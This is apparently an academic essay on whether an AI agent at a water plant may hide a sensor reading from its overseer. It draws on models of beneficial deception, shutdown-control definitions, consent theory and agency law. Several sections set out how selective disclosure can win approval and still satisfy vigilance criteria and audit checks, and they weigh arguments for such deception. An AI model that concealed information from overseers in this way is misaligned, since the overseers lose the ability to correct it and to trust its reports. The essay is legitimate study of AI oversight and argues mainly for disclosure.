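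Interference can also help people who make mistakes. Suppose a user must choose between two options for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A long manual would tell her which is better and by how much, while a short summary would tell her only which is better. In Emmons and colleagues' model of error, people choose wrongly more often when the options seem close in value. With the summary, she expects the better option to be worth 4 and picks it about 98% of the time. With the manual, she picks it only about 87% of the time, because she often errs when the difference is 1. Her average payoff is 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, so the assistant gives her the summary.

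Few people would object to that summary, since it contains the fact she needs. A more troubling example is an assistant that tries to learn whether a user prefers machines built for graphics processors or ordinary ones, so that it can serve her better later. Only ordinary machines are available, so it makes one look like the other kind and watches which she chooses. Being able to send her messages does not by itself remove the assistant's incentive to deceive her. The incentive disappears if she can also tell the assistant her preferences, or if she is willing to signal them through her choices.

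Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game in which a human chooses among five products. Each product's value is the sum of two numbers. She sees the first number for every product, the AI sees the second for some of them, and the AI can hide products from her. When she chose almost at random, the AI did best by hiding four of the five, which amounts to choosing for her, even though it knew less than she did. When she chose carefully, hiding too many products wasted what she knew. When the AI saw none of the second numbers, hiding products only lowered the payoff.

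The officer at the plant has only two options, so an agent that hides the one reading that would have changed her mind does much the same as the AI that leaves a single product on the shelf.

### What hiding the reading gains

In the protective omission case, the town loses 5 on average if the AI hides the bad reading, because the officer approves and the reading is real one time in ten. If the AI shows the reading to an officer who stops the plant at any bad reading, the town loses 10, so hiding it reduces the average loss by 5.

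But the agent could show her the reading and add that nine in ten such readings are faults. An officer who understands that figure will compare an expected loss of 5 with a certain loss of 10, and approve. Hiding the reading would lead to the same result, so it gains nothing. It helps only if she can't use the figure or the agent can't get it to her, perhaps because the only channel is a warning light that is either on or off.

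| What the agent does | What the officer does | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hides the reading | Approves | 5 |
| Shows the reading | Stops at any bad reading | 10 |
| Shows the reading and the 0.9 estimate | Weighs them and approves | 5 |
| Shows the reading | Has someone inspect the sensor, then decides | 1, plus the inspection |

The agent's comparison leaves out the option in the last row, which is to inspect the sensor. If an inspection can settle whether the sensor is broken, the officer needs to stop the plant only when the reading is real. Inspecting is worthwhile whenever it costs less than the 4 it saves. The saving is the same as in the off-switch game because the inspection gives her the knowledge that the game assumes she has. If the agent hides the reading, she doesn't know she has a reason to send anyone to inspect.

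Being honest with the officer can add little to the expected loss even if she sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose she panics and stops the plant one time in five, even after the agent explains the odds. The expected loss with disclosure is then 6 (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10), only 1 more than if the agent hides the reading.

The saving also depends on the agent's estimate of the chance that the reading is real. Hiding is better than stopping only if the true chance is below 20%. If the agent estimates 10% but the true chance is 25%, hiding has an expected loss of 12.5, which is worse than stopping every time. The officer might notice this error if she saw the readings, because too many would turn out to be real. And even if the agent is right that a reading is false, hiding it leaves the plant with a broken sensor that nobody knows about, which may miss the next real danger.

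### Whether honesty has a price

The calculation so far includes only losses from stoppages and bad water. Garber and colleagues concede that the payoff in such models may omit part of what the human cares about, so maximising it is not always best for her. The officer may care about not being deceived. Suppose each deception adds a loss of *k*, in the same units. Hiding the reading then gives a loss of 5 + *k*, while showing it to an officer who always stops gives a loss of 10, so disclosure is better once *k* exceeds 5. For the officer who panics one time in five, disclosure is better once *k* exceeds 1.

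Someone has to set *k*. If the agent estimates it, the agent decides for her how much honesty is worth to her, and an agent that distrusts her judgment about sensors may also give little weight to her wish to know. If someone fixes *k* in advance, it protects her mainly when the stakes are small. Suppose the stakes were 100 times higher, with a loss of 1,000 from stopping and 5,000 from bad water. Hiding the reading would then reduce the loss by 500, and a *k* of 6 or 60 would be too small to prevent the deception. The agent would be honest with her about minor decisions but deceive her about serious ones, where the town most needs a second opinion.

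One could instead treat the interest in not being deceived as a constraint that the agent may not violate, however much it expects to gain. Work on corrigibility, the property of accepting human correction, usually takes this approach. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) quotes a 2015 definition by Nate Soares and co-authors, under which a corrigible system must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and must not attempt to manipulate or deceive them. It should also repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it.

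The ban on manipulation has no exception for deception that helps the programmers. If we put the officer in the programmers' place, the protective omission violates the ban, even though the agent would stop if she pressed the button. The omission arguably also violates the requirement about safety measures, since the agent believes a sensor is broken and does not report it.

Under such a constraint, the agent can still influence her openly by recommending approval, explaining the odds or asking for a second person to look at the data. But an absolute ban on deception is hard to defend in extreme cases. If a mistaken shutdown would kill hundreds of people and nothing else could prevent it, refusing to hide one misleading number seems more fanatical than principled. Most people who think deception is wrong allow exceptions for emergencies.

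An exception for emergencies lets the agent judge when there is an emergency, and the officer cannot review a judgment she does not know about. A strict rule against deception therefore seems better for a system under supervision, even though it will sometimes cause a needless stoppage in the town. The officer's check is useful only if it also works on nights when the agent is wrong, and the agent cannot reliably tell which nights those are. This is a better reason for the rule than her dignity, which would be a weak reason alone because needless stoppages mostly harm other people.

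### What a vigilant overseer can and cannot catch

The ban on manipulation is hard to express mathematically, partly because it concerns what a system tries to do. Carey and Everitt instead consider a case in which a human may ask an AI to shut down, and define control in terms of the AI's behaviour and its effects.

| Term | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Obedience | The AI shuts down whenever the human asks |
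| Vigilance | The human asks for shutdown whenever, on the information she has, letting the AI continue would be worse for her on average |
| Caution | Shutdown would leave her, on average, no worse off than a neutral baseline |
| Shutdown instructability | The AI is obedient and cautious, and ensures that she is vigilant |
| Shutdown alignment | The AI shuts down whenever, on her information, shutdown would be better, whether or not she asks |
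| Non-obstruction | If her values and requests changed in specified ways, the AI would still leave her at least as well off as shutdown |

Caution is meant to stop an AI from making itself so indispensable that a sensible human would never dare to switch it off. Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown-instructable AI leaves the human no worse off, on average, than the baseline. A cautious, shutdown-aligned AI also meets this standard, but it may do so without respecting the human's decisions.

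They show this with a chatbot whose user may or may not want to keep talking. One policy, "respect-obey", doesn't manipulate her and does what she asks. Another, "manipulate-invert", manipulates her request and then does the opposite. Because it has inferred what she values, it shuts down when she would be better off without it. It is therefore shutdown-aligned, even though it manipulates and disobeys her.

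An agent at the plant could do the same. It would arrange the display so that the officer pressed stop on safe nights and approved on dangerous ones, and then do the reverse of whatever she chose. The town would get the right result every time, but nobody would say she was in control of the plant.

Carey and Everitt then suppose that the user's values change and she just wants the bot to do as she asks. Manipulate-invert now gives her −1, while shutting down would give her 0, so the policy is obstructive. They prove that an AI is non-obstructive under every change of values and behaviour that leaves her vigilant if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance.

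The protective agent is a harder case for these definitions because it obeys. Whether it also ensures vigilance depends on how we determine what the officer's information implies. Carey and Everitt use the information she has, but they calculate its implications from the agent's actual policy, including how the agent selects its reports. An officer can therefore fail to be vigilant by trusting a report more than is warranted, like the one who approved every night because the agent always said "fine".

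In the protective omission, however, approving is the better choice even when the agent has hidden a reading, because the average loss is 5 from approving and 10 from stopping. Suppose also that nights without a hidden reading are safe. The officer who approves is then vigilant. The agent would obey her if she pressed stop, and the agent is also cautious if we take a stopped plant as the neutral baseline. So it counts as shutdown-instructable, even though it hid the reading to keep her from stopping it.

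Carey and Everitt write that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance cannot avoid shutdown through threats, deception or withholding information. This seems true only of shutdowns that the overseer had good reason to order, given the information she received. They accept that other kinds of manipulation remain possible. An agent might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant human would let it continue because the good outweighed the harm.

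Harmful concealment can also pass the test. Suppose on one night in ten the agent hides a bad reading it knows to be real, and the other nine nights are safe. Approving every night costs 5 on average (0.1 × 50), which is less than stopping every night. The officer's screen looks the same on all ten nights, so she is vigilant if she approves each time. With full disclosure, she would stop the plant only on the dangerous night, and the average cost would fall to 1.

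Vigilance therefore guarantees that she never lets the agent run when, given what it has shown her, she would do better on average by stopping it. But the agent may have shown her little. Carey and Everitt point out that a person can be vigilant with any amount of information, for instance by always asking for shutdown. More information lets her be vigilant while asking for shutdown less often.

The same concealment also limits which changes of mind she can act on. Suppose the town comes to regard bad water as four times as serious, a loss of 200. Approving every night now means an average loss of 20, so she ought to stop the plant. But she still sees one good reading, trusts it and approves. She is no longer vigilant, so the theorem about non-obstruction does not cover this change in her values.

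Some proposed designs make an AI indifferent to whether the human asks it to shut down. That removes one incentive to deceive her, but Carey and Everitt note that it gives the AI no incentive to inform her properly. Their own algorithm treats control as a constraint. The AI maximises reward, but considers only policies that are obedient and cautious and keep the human vigilant with certainty, so no amount of reward can compensate for a lapse. A serious difficulty, they admit, is that vigilance and caution depend on the human's true values, and an AI that already knew those would need her instructions much less. A narrower rule, such as displaying any reading that contradicts the one on the screen, would protect the officer in fewer situations but would not require the AI to know her values.

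### Good outcomes without control

The protective omission may well leave the town better off, but the officer is not in control. What happens that night depends on the agent's estimates of how likely a fault is and how bad a stoppage would be. Even if she had been more worried about bad water than the agent assumed, she would have approved, because she would have seen only the good reading. An officer who sees both readings and stops the plant needlessly has more control, even though the result is worse.

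A defender of the agent can grant all this and still ask why control matters. Oversight is a tool, and Sterz and colleagues think its main purpose is to reduce risk. Over 100 nights like this one, the town loses 500 with the protective agent and 1,000 with honest displays and an officer who always stops. The extra loss falls on people who need water, none of whom agreed to bear it to keep the officer well informed. She might even thank the agent afterwards, since by her own standards it spared her a mistake. If her control makes everyone worse off, including her, it is hard to see why anyone should want it.

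This is a strong argument about what to value, and we cannot answer it by saying that control is worth any loss. But it supports deception only if there is no honest way to get the same benefit. If the officer really stops the plant at every bad reading, her managers can find this out and openly give such decisions to someone else, or to the agent. That would save the same 500. It would also let other people set limits on the agent and check how well it judges sensor faults, which they have no reason to do while they believe she makes the decisions.

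The argument also relies on the AI being right about the overseer. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, an AI's only goal is to satisfy an operator's preferences, which it learns from her behaviour. She wants one of three actions. The AI expects that if it manipulates her, she will request the next action on the list instead of the one she wants, so it manipulates her and corrects for the shift. This does better than honest obedience if its model of her is right, but has an expected payoff of −2/3 if the model is wrong. An AI that follows her request without manipulating her gets +2/3 in either case, because it does not need to know how she responds to manipulation.

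These replies don't apply to every case. The decision may be urgent, with nobody else available, and independent tests may already have confirmed the agent's estimate of the fault. Hiding the reading would then probably give the best result, and someone who cares only about results should accept the deception. But they should also accept that the agent made the decision, even though the log shows that the officer approved it.

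## Whether an approval won by selective disclosure authorises anything

An approval changes what someone may do. Before the officer at the water plant pressed the button, the agent had no permission to skip the filter stage, and afterwards it apparently did. But deception can prevent an approval from giving permission, even when the deceived person clearly says yes. If that happened here, the agent ran the plant without permission all night, even if the log records an approval.

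### The argument from consent

For the selective report, the argument runs as follows:

1. The agent may skip the filter stage only if the officer validly approves.
2. An approval is valid only if the person giving it has the material facts, meaning those that would reasonably affect her decision.
3. The bad test result was a material fact, and the agent withheld it.
4. Therefore the officer did not validly approve, and the agent had no permission to skip the stage.

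The plant's rules make the first premise true, but they limit what the argument can establish. A patient who consents to an operation waives a right over her own body, but the officer cannot waive the townspeople's right to safe water. The agent would still wrong the town by supplying dangerous water, even if she knowingly approved it. Her approval lifts only the rule that forbids the agent to change the water treatment on its own. Her approval resembles a patient's consent because in both cases one party must not act until another has decided.

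The second premise is most familiar from medicine. *Lies, Control, and Consent* (Bromwich and Millum, 2018) notes that doctors and researchers take it very seriously when someone conceals information relevant to a person's decision. It cites a 1986 history by Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, written with Nancy King, which distinguishes two meanings of "informed consent". The first is an autonomous authorisation, which a person gives intentionally, with substantial understanding and without others controlling her. The second is consent that satisfies an institution's rules, such as a signature on the right form. The officer's approval is informed consent only in the second sense, because she didn't understand that the tests conflicted and the agent had made sure she wouldn't.

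Taken literally, though, the second premise invalidates too many approvals. Bromwich and Millum describe a case in which Candace asks to store some antique skis in Courtney's basement, and Courtney agrees. Neither knows that the skis once belonged to Stalin. Courtney would have refused if she had known, but it is hard to believe that Candace is storing them without Courtney's consent. The officer in the honest gap is in Courtney's position, since neither she nor the agent has the bad reading.

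### Which missing facts defeat an approval

The skis case comes from Dougherty's *Sex, Lies, and Consent* (2013), where he raises it as a difficulty for his own view. He argues that people have not validly consented if they were deceived about a "deal-breaker", a feature that makes them unwilling all things considered. His subject is sexual deception, but he also argues from more ordinary cases. In one, Aisha wants to bring her Chihuahua into a friend's apartment. She knows that he loathes Chihuahuas, so she tells him the dog is a Great Dane. He hands over the key, but he has not agreed to let in a Chihuahua.

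Dougherty's explanation is that we waive only the rights we intend to waive, and that our intentions contain restrictions we never think about. Someone who agrees to a visit from a dog does not agree to a visit from a rabid one, even if rabies never crosses his mind. In the same way, the officer agreed to skip the stage only on a night with clean tests, and the tests that night were not clean. The view implies that Courtney did not consent either. Dougherty accepts this, but says that Candace's justifiable ignorance fully excuses her.

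Bromwich and Millum think this makes consent too fragile. If any undiscovered deal-breaker defeated it, anyone seeking consent would have to look for deal-breakers, just as a doctor must check whether a patient with a head injury can still make decisions. They think the problem is what the person asking for consent discloses, rather than what the other person understands. Someone who knows a decisive fact, and has reason to think it decisive, can control the decision by hiding it. The agent behind the selective report does this, as does a doctor in one of their examples who leaves a serious side effect off the list she gives her patient.

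In *Deception and Consent*, a later survey of the debate, Dougherty calls views like these "awareness-first" and "duty-first". On an awareness-first view, valid consent depends on what the consenting person knows. On a duty-first view, it depends on whether the person seeking consent carried out certain duties, such as duties of disclosure. The two views give different results at the plant.

| Variant | Awareness-first | Duty-first |
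|---|---|---|
| Lie | Approval invalid | Approval invalid |
| Selective report | Approval invalid | Approval invalid |
| Protective omission | Approval invalid | Approval invalid, unless a kind motive cancels the duty |
| Honest gap | Approval invalid, but the agent's ignorance excuses it | Approval valid |
| Agreed filter | Approval valid only if she accepted the risk of missing this reading | Approval valid if her rule covers this reading |

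The duty-first view suits the plant better because the agent can comply with a duty to show what it has, while nobody can check whether an unknown fact has already invalidated an approval. So we should replace the second premise with a narrower one: an approval is invalid if the party seeking it withheld a fact that it owed the approver and had reason to think decisive, and the approver would have refused had she known that fact.

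Some philosophers think even this is too strict. Neil Manson holds that deception defeats consent only when it hides a strong deal-breaker, a fact that would still have put the person off if circumstances had been somewhat different. Hiding a fact that would only just have changed the decision does not defeat consent. On his view, the approval of a bold officer who would only just have refused might still be valid despite the selective report, while a cautious officer's would not. Bromwich and Millum reply that the deceiver controls both decisions equally, since he only needs to hide a fact that would sway the person in the actual circumstances. This seems right, because the bold officer would also have refused if the agent had not prevented it.

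*Consent and Deception*, a response to Dougherty, also defends treating some deceptions as less serious than others. *Not What I Agreed To* argues that people may keep certain facts private from a sexual partner, even when those facts would be deal-breakers for the partner. Privacy is a good reason for leniency between lovers, but the agent has no privacy interest in the plant's test results and is supposed to supply them.

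The officer might have approved even if she had seen both readings. In that case the bad reading was not decisive, and her approval is still valid on Dougherty's view and on Bromwich and Millum's, although the agent wronged her by hiding the reading. Usually nobody can establish afterwards what she would have done, because she never faced that choice. Since the agent created this uncertainty, it would be unfair to resolve it in the agent's favour. The plant should therefore presume that a reading was decisive if the agent hid it because it might affect her answer.

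The protective omission raises the opposite difficulty, because the agent is fairly sure the officer would have refused, but thinks she would have been wrong to. Dougherty says we must respect the reasons people actually have for refusing sex, however bad they are. An officer who decides for a town has less freedom to refuse for bad reasons. If she refused every request made on the thirteenth of the month, and the agent's message left out the date, her approval would arguably still be valid, because the date has nothing to do with the water. But a failed test is relevant to the water, even when it is probably a fault. An officer who stops the plant over such a reading gives a relevant fact too much weight, but weighing the relevant facts is her job. Her approval is therefore invalid in the protective omission too.

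### What she approved and why she approved it

There is a legal argument for upholding the approval. Anglo-American law distinguishes fraud about the nature of an act ("fraud in the factum") from fraud about the reasons for agreeing to it ("fraud in the inducement"). In sexual cases, where writers have debated the distinction most, disguising a sexual act as a medical procedure is the first kind and lying about one's romantic intentions is the second. On the traditional view, only the first makes the act non-consensual. The officer knew that the agent would skip one filter stage overnight, and she was mistaken only about the reasons for doing it.

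The distinction is hard to apply because the nature of an act depends on how we describe it. If the officer approved "skipping a filter stage", the agent did what she approved, but if she approved "skipping a filter stage after clean tests", it did something else. Dougherty's survey reports that critics have found no principled way to decide what belongs in the description. They also find it arbitrary to apply the distinction to sex when fraud of either kind typically undoes an exchange of property.

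The distinction is more useful for deciding what follows from a defective approval. Contract law generally treats an agreement as void, meaning it never had any effect, if fraud kept a party from knowing what she was signing. If fraud only gave her a bad reason to sign, the agreement is usually voidable, meaning it stands until she sets it aside. *Defences Of Agents Against Their Principals Continued*, from an old legal treatise, adds that a later endorsement can validate an agent's voidable act but not a void one. In *CompoSecure, L.L.C. v. CardUX, LLC* (2018), for example, an American court found that one provision of a company's rules made a sales agreement voidable, not void, and that the parties had implicitly endorsed it.

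If the button had been labelled "mute alarm" but made the agent skip the filter stage, the officer's approval would be void. The selective report looks more like a voidable case, but that treats the agent too leniently. Voidability mainly protects people who relied on an agreement in good faith. A technician who closed a valve because the officer had approved the change did nothing wrong, and the plant should treat the approval as valid for him until somebody withdraws it. The agent knew the approval was defective because it had caused the defect, so the approval never gave the agent permission.

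### What agency law adds

Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, has detailed rules about approval. It calls the person who acts the "agent" and the person she acts for the "principal". The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006) is an influential summary of the American rules.

Under section 8.11 of the Restatement, an agent must make reasonable efforts to give the principal facts that are material to the agent's duties or that the principal would want. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) lists this among an agent's fiduciary duties, the duties of someone who must act for another's benefit. Section 4.06 of the Restatement covers ratification, in which a principal endorses an act that an agent has already done without authority. Ratification does not bind a principal who lacked material facts and did not know she lacked them. The Ninth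 Circuit's model jury instruction, *4.7 Ratification*, likewise requires a conscious decision made with "full and complete knowledge of all relevant events".

The officer approved the change beforehand, however, so the rules on ratification do not strictly apply. The Restatement's definition of actual authority fits better. An agent has authority if, when it acts, it reasonably believes from what the principal has expressed that she wants it to act that way. An agent that hid a reading because the officer might refuse cannot reasonably believe that she wants it to go ahead. The agent in the honest gap can reasonably believe this, so agency law gives the same result as the duty-first view in both cases.

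Agency law applies to software only by analogy. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes a comment in the Restatement that a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent, and that programs are at present "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that a human agent agrees to act under the principal's control, whereas software does not. A duty to pass on known facts also depends on what an AI "knows", which is unclear. At the plant we can avoid this last problem by asking which readings were in the agent's data. Because of the other two problems, we can use agency law to work out what a fair approval requires, but not to show that the AI has broken the law.

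### Whether a deceived stop counts

The officer can also be deceived into stopping the plant. Suppose the agent shows her the bad reading and hides the good one, because its training rewarded it for avoiding difficult nights, and she presses stop. If hiding a reading invalidates her approval, it may seem that it should also invalidate her decision to stop.

An order to stop is valid even if the overseer lacked relevant information, because it withdraws permission rather than granting it. Dougherty notes that a customer who has let a hairdresser touch her hair can typically withdraw her consent at any point. Under the Restatement, a principal's revocation generally takes effect as soon as the agent has notice of it, whatever her reasons and whatever she knew. Someone who refuses for a foolish or mistaken reason has still refused. So if an officer orders an agent to stop without knowing about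 a good reading, the agent must stop, even though she would have let it continue had she known.

It would be dangerous to treat a stop order as invalid whenever the overseer lacked a material fact. An agent could ignore almost any order by finding something she didn't know and judging it material, so the stop button would work only when the agent agreed with her. By contrast, an agent that treats a doubtful approval as invalid only has to ask again.

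Still, stopping the plant is more than a refusal because it cuts off a town's water, and the town has its own complaint if the agent brought this about by deception. A deceived officer has no more control over a stop than over an approval, but the stop binds the agent anyway. Someone who wants to harm the town could exploit this by feeding her false alarms. Even then, the agent should obey, show her the missing reading and ask whether she wants to restart. Suppose a ten-hour stoppage does 10 units of harm, spread evenly over that time. If she has the missing reading within half an hour and restarts at once, the deception does the town at most 0.5 units of harm.

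This works because the plant can restart. A surgical robot that stops halfway through an operation may do irreversible harm, so its stop command must mean something else, such as "make the patient safe and hand over to the surgeon". The overseer can still withdraw permission for the rest of the plan without giving reasons, but she and the designers must agree beforehand on what the machine does instead.

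### Agreeing to be shown less

In the agreed filter, the officer told the agent to drop a certain kind of reading. The Restatement allows something similar in section 8.06, which sets out when a principal's consent excuses otherwise disloyal conduct. The agent must disclose all material facts that it knows or should know, unless the principal has indicated "that the principal does not wish to know them". The consent must also concern a specific act, or acts of a specified type that are reasonably expected in the ordinary course of the relationship.

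An instruction to "leave out readings from sensor 7 that are less than 5% over the limit" meets the requirement about type, but "show me what you think I need" does not, because it lets the agent decide afterwards what the officer agreed to miss. Most filters therefore don't cover the protective omission, however sure the agent is that the reading is false.

The officer could still agree to a protective filter. If she knows that she panics at bad readings, she might tell the agent to withhold any it rates at least 90% likely to be faults. The agent would then act that night just as it did in the protective omission, but with her authorisation.

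The overseer has to be properly informed when she sets a rule about what the agent may hide from her. Suppose the agent tells her only that 198 of the last 200 alarms from a sensor were false, which makes filtering out that sensor's alarms look sensible. If the agent leaves out that the other two came from the most serious leaks in the plant's history, it has won her approval for the filter by selective disclosure, and she has not given informed approval for anything it later hides under the rule.

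The officer may also lack the power to set such a rule. Patients can decline to hear a prognosis because it concerns their own lives, but the officer holds information for the town. If the company employs her to look at bad readings, she cannot excuse herself. Her managers would have to agree to the filter, and the officer on the next shift would have to know about it.

Recent work on delegation to AI agents supports some of these limits. Mateescu, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), proposes five conditions for legitimate delegation:

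- authorisation that users can suspend, change or withdraw;
- a bounded scope;
- oversight that lets users reconstruct what the system did and why;
- contestability, or the ability to interrupt, revise and refuse;
- preservation of the human skills that supervision requires.

On this account, passively using a system or accepting a platform's general terms cannot count as authorisation, so an agent cannot justify a filter by pointing to a default setting that nobody examined. The officer also has to know that the rule is operating to be able to withdraw it. The screen could display "three readings withheld tonight under your rule", with a button to show them. An officer who sees this notice and approves without looking at the readings has a weaker complaint. LexPlug's *Flemming Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services Inc*, a summary of a 2018 American case, describes a similar rule for ratification,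 under which a person can ratify without knowing the material facts if they know facts that would lead a reasonable person to investigate.

The selective report could still pass many of the checks Mateescu suggests, such as explicit permissions, task limits, activity logs and override mechanisms. The officer gave explicit permission for one task, and the log records what the agent did with that permission. These checks cover how the agent uses its permission, so an auditor would also have to examine how the agent obtained it to catch the selective report.

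### After the deception comes to light

Suppose that at midnight a technician finds the bad reading in the sensor's own memory. The agent should act as though the officer never gave approval, so there is nothing for her to withdraw. It should put the filter stage back, or shut down safely if it can't. The officer should learn what the reading was and that the agent hid it, because the concealment gives her reason to doubt its other reports.

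If the AI left out the reading only because its connection was down, the approval is valid until the connection recovers at midnight and the reading arrives. Under the Restatement, an agent's authority ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer assent. The reading is such a circumstance, so the approval lapses even though no one has done wrong, and the agent must ask again.

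In both cases the officer may look at the two readings and approve the change for the rest of the night. It is less clear whether she can also approve what the agent has already done. In law, ratification is retroactive, and DeMott, in *Ratification*, describes it as binding the principal as if the agent had had authority all along. Bromwich and Millum, however, deny that later approval can repair flawed consent, since a past decision "does not become less controlled" when the person changes her mind about it.

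These positions are compatible, because ratification settles who bears the consequences of an act. A company that ratifies a contract has to pay for the goods, but this doesn't show that the agent was entitled to sign at the time. Likewise, the officer can adopt the night's work as the plant's own, but she cannot make it true that the agent had permission at ten o'clock. The log should show an invalid approval at 9.40 p.m. and a new one after midnight.

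The new approval must also meet the conditions for ratification. According to DeMott, the principal must know all the material facts and specify the conduct being endorsed. She describes a case in which a lawyer settled a client's injury claim for $25,000 without authority and stole the money. The client later recovered the same amount from a client protection fund, and the insurer argued that accepting it ratified the settlement. The court held that the client's actions did not clearly amount to ratification. DeMott also notes that under American law, a principal who ratifies only to avoid a loss does not release the agent from liability. Similarly, the officer does not excuse the deception by letting the plant run until morning because stopping it in the middle of the night would do more damage.

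Silence should count as a refusal. In German law, someone who has dealt with an unauthorised agent can demand that the principal say whether she ratifies, and if she doesn't answer within two weeks, this counts as a refusal. DeMott reports that an early version of the Principles of European Contract Law, a set of model rules, treated silence as ratification, but a later version reversed this. The plant could restore the filter stage automatically if the officer doesn't answer within, say, fifteen minutes.

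If the agent selects the evidence for the second approval too, that approval is no better than the first. *California Civil Code § 2314* lets a principal rescind a ratification made with "imperfect knowledge of the material facts". Page's older treatise, *The Law Of Contracts*, makes an exception for people who have acted on the ratification in good faith. But rescinding an approval can't take back water that people have already drunk, so the officer should base her second decision on data straight from the sensors.

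### Ministers, generals and their staff

Ministers sign orders based on briefings that officials have selected, and generals approve attacks using summaries from their staff. If selective disclosure makes the officer's approval invalid, then perhaps most government decisions are invalid too. That would be absurd, so the argument from consent must set too strict a standard for valid approval.

On this argument, selective disclosure is wrong only when it withholds a decisive fact that the decision-maker is owed. A minister whose officials withhold such a fact is in the same position as the officer, and the law doesn't exempt public bodies. An annotation in the Georgia Code (2020) cites a 1951 case for the rule that a body such as a city council must have full knowledge of all material facts to ratify an act. The minister's order may still bind her subordinates, as the officer's approval protected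 the technician. But the officials who deceived her cannot claim that she authorised what they did.

Ordinary briefings are more trustworthy than the agent's report because ministers can check their staff's accounts in ways the officer may not be able to check the agent's. A minister can ask an official what he left out, put the same question to the official's deputy and compare their answers. The officer can question the agent, but if she asks a second copy of the same system, it will probably have the same tendencies.

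Other people also contradict officials. A finance ministry has its own figures, an opposition party has its own informants, and both gain from exposing a misleading briefing. But the officer at the plant at night may have no source except the agent.

Officials also have something to lose. Suppose an official gains 1 unit if the minister approves his plan, and loses 40 if she discovers that he hid a decisive fact. Hiding it is a bad bet if his chance of being caught is above 1/40, or 2.5%. No chance of discovery will deter an agent that loses nothing by being caught. *Governing AI Agents* warns that financial rewards may not change how an AI agent pursues its goals, that monitoring may fail if agents work at great speed and scale, and that it is unclear how fines or social sanctions could apply to them. Developers can penalise concealment during training, but if they penalise only what they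 detect, the system may learn to hide things better.

This comparison sometimes favours the AI. A minister who reads a secret intelligence briefing may be unable to question its source, and rivals may be barred from seeing it. Some AI systems are also easier to check than any official. Engineers can change one reading and rerun the system on the same evening's data, which nobody can do with a civil servant. If a plant did this regularly and gave the officer independent access to the sensors, her approvals might be better informed than those of many ministers. A general who depends on a single aide he cannot question or contradict has the same problem as the officer, even though the aide is human.

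## Whether a deceived overseer can be blamed

If the officer approved the request without reading it, the agent's deception would still invalidate her approval, but the town could fairly complain that she was careless. Whether she is to blame for the water is therefore a separate question from whether she authorised the change. Her obvious defence is that she didn't know about the bad reading.

### When ignorance excuses

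The classic account of this defence is in Book 3 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Aristotle says that people deserve pardon for what they do because of ignorance of "particulars", such as what they are doing, to whom, and with what. One of his examples is a person who gives someone medicine to save him but kills him instead. The officer made this kind of mistake, because she knew that the town needed safe water but didn't know that a test had failed. Aristotle does not excuse ignorance of general rules, so an officer who saw both readings and thought failed tests didn't matter could not use this defence.

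He also distinguishes acting *because of* ignorance from acting *in* ignorance. Someone who is drunk may not know what he is doing, but he does it because he is drunk. Suppose the officer was drunk on duty and would have given her approval no matter what the screen showed. The fact that the agent hid the reading from her then made no difference to her decision, so it cannot excuse her.

Aristotle adds that the act is involuntary only if the person regrets it. Regret matters to the excuse because it is evidence of what she would have done had she known the missing fact. If the officer learns about the failed test and doesn't regret her approval, she might well have approved anyway.

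Philosophers now discuss this excuse under the epistemic condition, the part of moral responsibility that concerns what a person was aware of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) lists four things a person may need to be aware of: what she is doing, its moral significance, its consequences and her alternatives. The officer knew she was skipping a filter stage and knew she could stop the plant instead. She was not aware of the likely consequences, or of the fact that made the act wrong.

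Some philosophers think a general awareness of possible harm is enough for blame, while others require a belief about the specific harm that occurred. Everyone who works at a water plant knows that skipping a filter stage can make people ill. But if that knowledge were enough, the officer would be to blame for any harm from any change she approved, however good the evidence for it. She is to blame only if she has at least some reason to think this change might do harm tonight.

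### Rosen's regress and his critics

Ignorance does not excuse a person who is to blame for being ignorant. Rosen (2003), in *Culpability and Ignorance*, defends the principle that someone who acts from ignorance is culpable for the act only if she is culpable for the ignorance. Together with some other plausible claims, this principle leads to a surprising conclusion.

Suppose the plant's manual tells officers to open the sensor log before approving any change, and the log would have shown the bad reading. The officer never opened the log because she had not read that page of the manual. By Rosen's principle, she is to blame for the approval only if she is to blame for not knowing about the reading. She could not decide to believe in a reading she had never seen, so her fault must lie in something she did or failed to do earlier, which here would be not reading that page.

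But she is to blame for that failure only if she knew at the time that it was wrong, or was to blame for not knowing. If she thought the manual was a formality, we have to look for an earlier fault. The search ends only when we find a moment when she knew she should do something and knowingly didn't do it. Such moments are probably rare, so the argument would excuse most people who do wrong out of ignorance.

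Rosen (1999), in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, presents this as scepticism about responsibility, not morality. A kleptomaniac who takes a candy bar acts wrongly, but whether she is to blame is a separate question. According to Harman (2011), in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, Rosen argues elsewhere that we never know that anyone is blameworthy, because we never know that someone acted wrongly with full awareness. If he is right, an inquiry at the plant could find that the officer broke the rules, but never that she deserved blame.

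Most philosophers think the argument must contain a mistake, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways of resisting it. Alexander Guerrero argues that a person can be to blame for an act if she knew it might well be wrong and did it anyway. On this view, an officer who thought "it's strange that there is only one reading tonight" and approved would be to blame, even though she didn't know about the second test.

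William FitzPatrick allows blame even when the overseer had no such doubt. He thinks people are culpable for ignorance that comes from failing to make an inquiry others could reasonably have expected of them, given their abilities and opportunities, if they failed because of a vice such as laziness or overconfidence. They need not have recognised the vice. Neil Levy objects that we can't reasonably expect people to correct a fault that they have no reason, from their own point of view, to see as one.

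Other critics think a person can be directly responsible for failing to notice or remember something. In George Sher's example, Alessandra leaves her dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school. A dispute there takes hours, she forgets the dog, and it collapses from the heat. She bears the dog no ill will and had no reason to expect the delay. Sher thinks she is still to blame because she should and could have remembered.

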